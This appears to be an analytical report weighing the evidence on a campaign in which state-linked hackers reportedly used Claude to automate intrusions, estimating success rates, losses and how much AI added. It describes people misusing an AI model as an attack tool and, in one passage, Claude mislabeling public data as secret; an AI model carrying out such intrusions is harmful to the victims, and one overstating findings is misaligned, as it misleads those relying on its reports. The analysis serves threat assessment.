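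Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. But they spread the work over many accounts and routed it through a private network that disguised its origin, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to be seen. They may just have wanted the best tool available.

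China denies involvement. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making the allegation without evidence.

#### What has come out since

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for severe risks, repeated the main claims under oath in December 2025. He added that most of the infiltration attempts failed and that Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He based the attribution on the disguised network, the choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Someone could fake the hours, so the network is probably better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published that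 evidence.

In June 2026 Guru and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Other organisations have repeated the story without adding evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents the 80–90% figure as an established finding, citing Anthropic. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks, attributes the case to a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic had expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, but in September 2026 it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which may just be looser wording.

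The best independent evidence concerns a different campaign. Paganini (2026) reports in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an unprotected folder of 2,431 files on a Hong Kong server in June 2026. The folder contained victims' source code, attack scripts and operators' notes in Chinese, from a campaign that had used Claude Code and a Chinese model to breach government systems. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, because outsiders have now seen a broadly similar operation. But it doesn't confirm any of the 2025 intrusions, and no victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed one.

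### How often did the attempts succeed?

If each target counts as one attempt and each confirmed break-in as a completion, four completions in 30 attempts give a completion rate of 13%. With so few attempts, the observed rate could differ a lot from the underlying rate by chance. The table gives intervals calculated with the Wilson method, a standard method for small samples. It also includes counts below four because "as many as four" could mean fewer.

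| Successful intrusions | Completion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 7% | 2% to 21% |
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 4 of 30 | 13% | 5% to 30% |

The choice between two and four matters less than the width of the intervals, but misreading the report matters far more. For example, CyberScoop's article opens with the claim that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, which would make the completion rate 100%.

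Even the interval of 5% to 30% is too narrow, because it assumes the targets were drawn independently from a larger population. The operators chose them for their intelligence value, and large technology companies and government agencies probably have better defences than most organisations. The operators also used the same framework against every target, so a single fault in it could have made many attempts fail.

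The rate could also be too low for this group. Anthropic's bans interrupted the campaign, and some targets may have escaped only because Claude was still scouting them. If that was true of ten, the rate among the targets the group went on to attack was 4 in 20, or 20%. A break-in that the operators finished with other tools would also look like a failure to Anthropic. But a campaign with no successes might never have become a published case, so 13% is a poor guide to other groups.

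### What did the victims lose?

At one technology company, Claude searched internal databases and picked out proprietary information. In other break-ins it extracted passwords, system configurations and what Anthropic calls sensitive operational data. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, banning the accounts wouldn't have ended the harm, though Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations may have helped them shut the intruders out.

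No published figure gives the volume of data or its value. Espionage is hard to price even with full information, because a spy agency doesn't normally sell what it steals, the victim still has the original, and the damage depends on what the thief later does with the copy. A stolen design might save a competitor years of research, or sit unread on a server in Beijing. If a government loses its negotiating position in a trade dispute, the harm may be very large but won't appear in any financial record.

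The cost of cleaning up is easier to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that each victim spent $1 million to $5 million on investigators, new passwords and rebuilt systems. For two to four victims, the total is $2 million to $20 million. The organisations that the group failed to breach would have spent smaller amounts checking their systems. These costs are a minimum because they leave out the theft itself, which could be worth anything from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars. Mengesha and colleagues would have an analyst abstain when a range reaches a hundredfold, and this one is much wider, so L should stay a description of what the group took, without a dollar total.

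Claude's tendency to exaggerate may also have influenced the description of the stolen data as "sensitive," unless Anthropic's investigators examined the data themselves. The operators had Claude sort the data by intelligence value, and it sometimes mislabeled public information as secret.

### Could the group have done it without AI?

Graham's preliminary estimate is that Claude did the work of a ten-person team for a single human operator. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. This would mean that AI caused about 90% of the harm only if the group would otherwise have left one operator to work alone.

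A state-sponsored group could instead assign more people, accept a slower campaign, concentrate on the best targets, or buy access from someone else. QTFY shows that some of these options exist in China. The company behind it does business with units of the Ministry of State Security, employs former soldiers, and has traded in access to victims' networks.

The table compares four invented alternatives with the real campaign, assuming that it achieved four intrusions.

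| What the group would have done without AI | Targets | Success rate | Intrusions | Share of the four attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned enough people to attack every target | 30 | 13% | 4 | None |
| Attacked half the targets, more carefully | 15 | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Attacked a third of the targets | 10 | 13% | 1.3 | 67% |
| Left one operator to work alone | 3 | 13% | 0.4 | 90% |

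If skilled hackers are scarce, the first row understates what AI added. Assigning ten people to these 30 targets would have taken them off other work, sparing some other victim. Using Claude, the group could attack that victim as well. The harm to that victim would be attributable to AI, but it would occur in a campaign that Anthropic never saw.

Ordinary automation is another alternative, and QTFY is again a useful comparison. The group's scanning system drew on a library of more than 200 ready-made exploits and handled over two million tasks on a single day in 2024. In May of that year, QTFY used the system to exploit a flaw in one security product and took data from more than 300 organisations. That is far more victims than GTG-1002 had, so AI isn't necessary for breaking into many networks at once.

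But QTFY's success depended on hundreds of organisations having the same flaw. The FBI and its partners also list eight occasions between 2018 and 2026 when the group scanned specific targets, such as election systems and a power company, and failed to get in. GTG-1002 had a list of particular organisations, and Claude could examine each one, try different weaknesses and decide which of the stolen records mattered. People have traditionally done that work, which is hard to automate with a fixed script. AI therefore probably helped most after the scanning, when someone had to work through each network separately.

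The second alternative in the table seems closest to what a well-funded agency would do, and the third is also plausible. An analyst who gave those two rows equal weight and ignored the others would attribute a little under half of the intrusions to AI. This is a guess, because nobody has publicly described the group's earlier work. The share attributable to Claude would be smaller, because the group could have tried another model, though the other models available in September 2025 may have been noticeably worse.

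### The finding

An analyst could summarise the case in three judgments, using ODNI's likelihood terms. The second judgment is conditional on the first being correct, and the third is conditional on the second.

- **Intrusions.** A group using Claude almost certainly (95–99%) broke into at least one of the roughly 30 targets. Confidence is moderate, because Anthropic's account is detailed and an official repeated it under oath, but no outsider has published evidence for it. The main assumption is that Anthropic checked the break-ins against something other than Claude's claims. Confirmation from a victim would strengthen the judgment. It would weaken if the partners who received the indicators had searched for the group and found nothing.
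- **Seriousness.** The group very likely (80–95%) took sensitive internal data from at least one victim. Confidence is moderate, since Anthropic describes the kinds of data but not the amounts. This assumes that the data really was sensitive and that Claude didn't just label it so. A victim's own damage assessment could change the judgment in either direction. There is no sound basis for a figure in dollars.
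- **What AI added.** At least one of the thefts likely (55–80%) would not have happened that autumn without AI. Confidence is low, because the judgment relies on a guess about how the group would otherwise have worked. The main assumption is that it couldn't have found about ten more skilled hackers without taking them off other victims. Evidence of how many organisations the same people attacked each month before they had Claude would do most to change this.

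The main claim, that AI caused a theft of sensitive data that would not otherwise have happened, is true only if all three judgments are right. Multiplying the low ends of their ranges gives a probability of 42% (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.55), and multiplying the high ends gives 75%. A reader who sees "almost certainly", "very likely" and "likely" could easily be more confident than that.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this kind of problem, which are models that link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one updates the others. If a victim confirmed that it had lost valuable designs, the first two probabilities would rise to nearly 100%, while the third would barely change. The headline probability would then depend almost entirely on what the analyst believes about the group's alternatives, so further research should concentrate on those.

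### What one case says about the rest

If the first judgment is right, by September 2025 people were using a commercial AI model to carry out most of the steps of a successful break-in. One case is enough to show that this is possible, but not how common it is. One detected campaign could mean there were about two if the provider detects half of them, or about 20 if it detects 5%.

GTG-1002 is also an extreme case, so it is a poor basis for estimating the harm done by the other banned hackers. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100 and called it the highest-risk actor they had observed, even though dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many techniques. It stood out because of the framework that joined its techniques together.

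The 13% completion rate doesn't apply to other groups either. Among the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, the known rates were 33% for the hacktivist with stolen keys and about 6% for the student espionage team. These groups differed in their skills, their targets and how much of their activity Anthropic could see, so averaging the three rates wouldn't describe any real population.

Anthropic wrote in its original report that the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models, although it could see only Claude. The Hunt.io discovery has since given that some support. Anthropic also wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 was poor evidence for that, because its operators had the skill and money to build the framework themselves. The free attack frameworks and the lone hacktivist later provided better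 evidence. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but that finding doesn't cover the attackers it never found.
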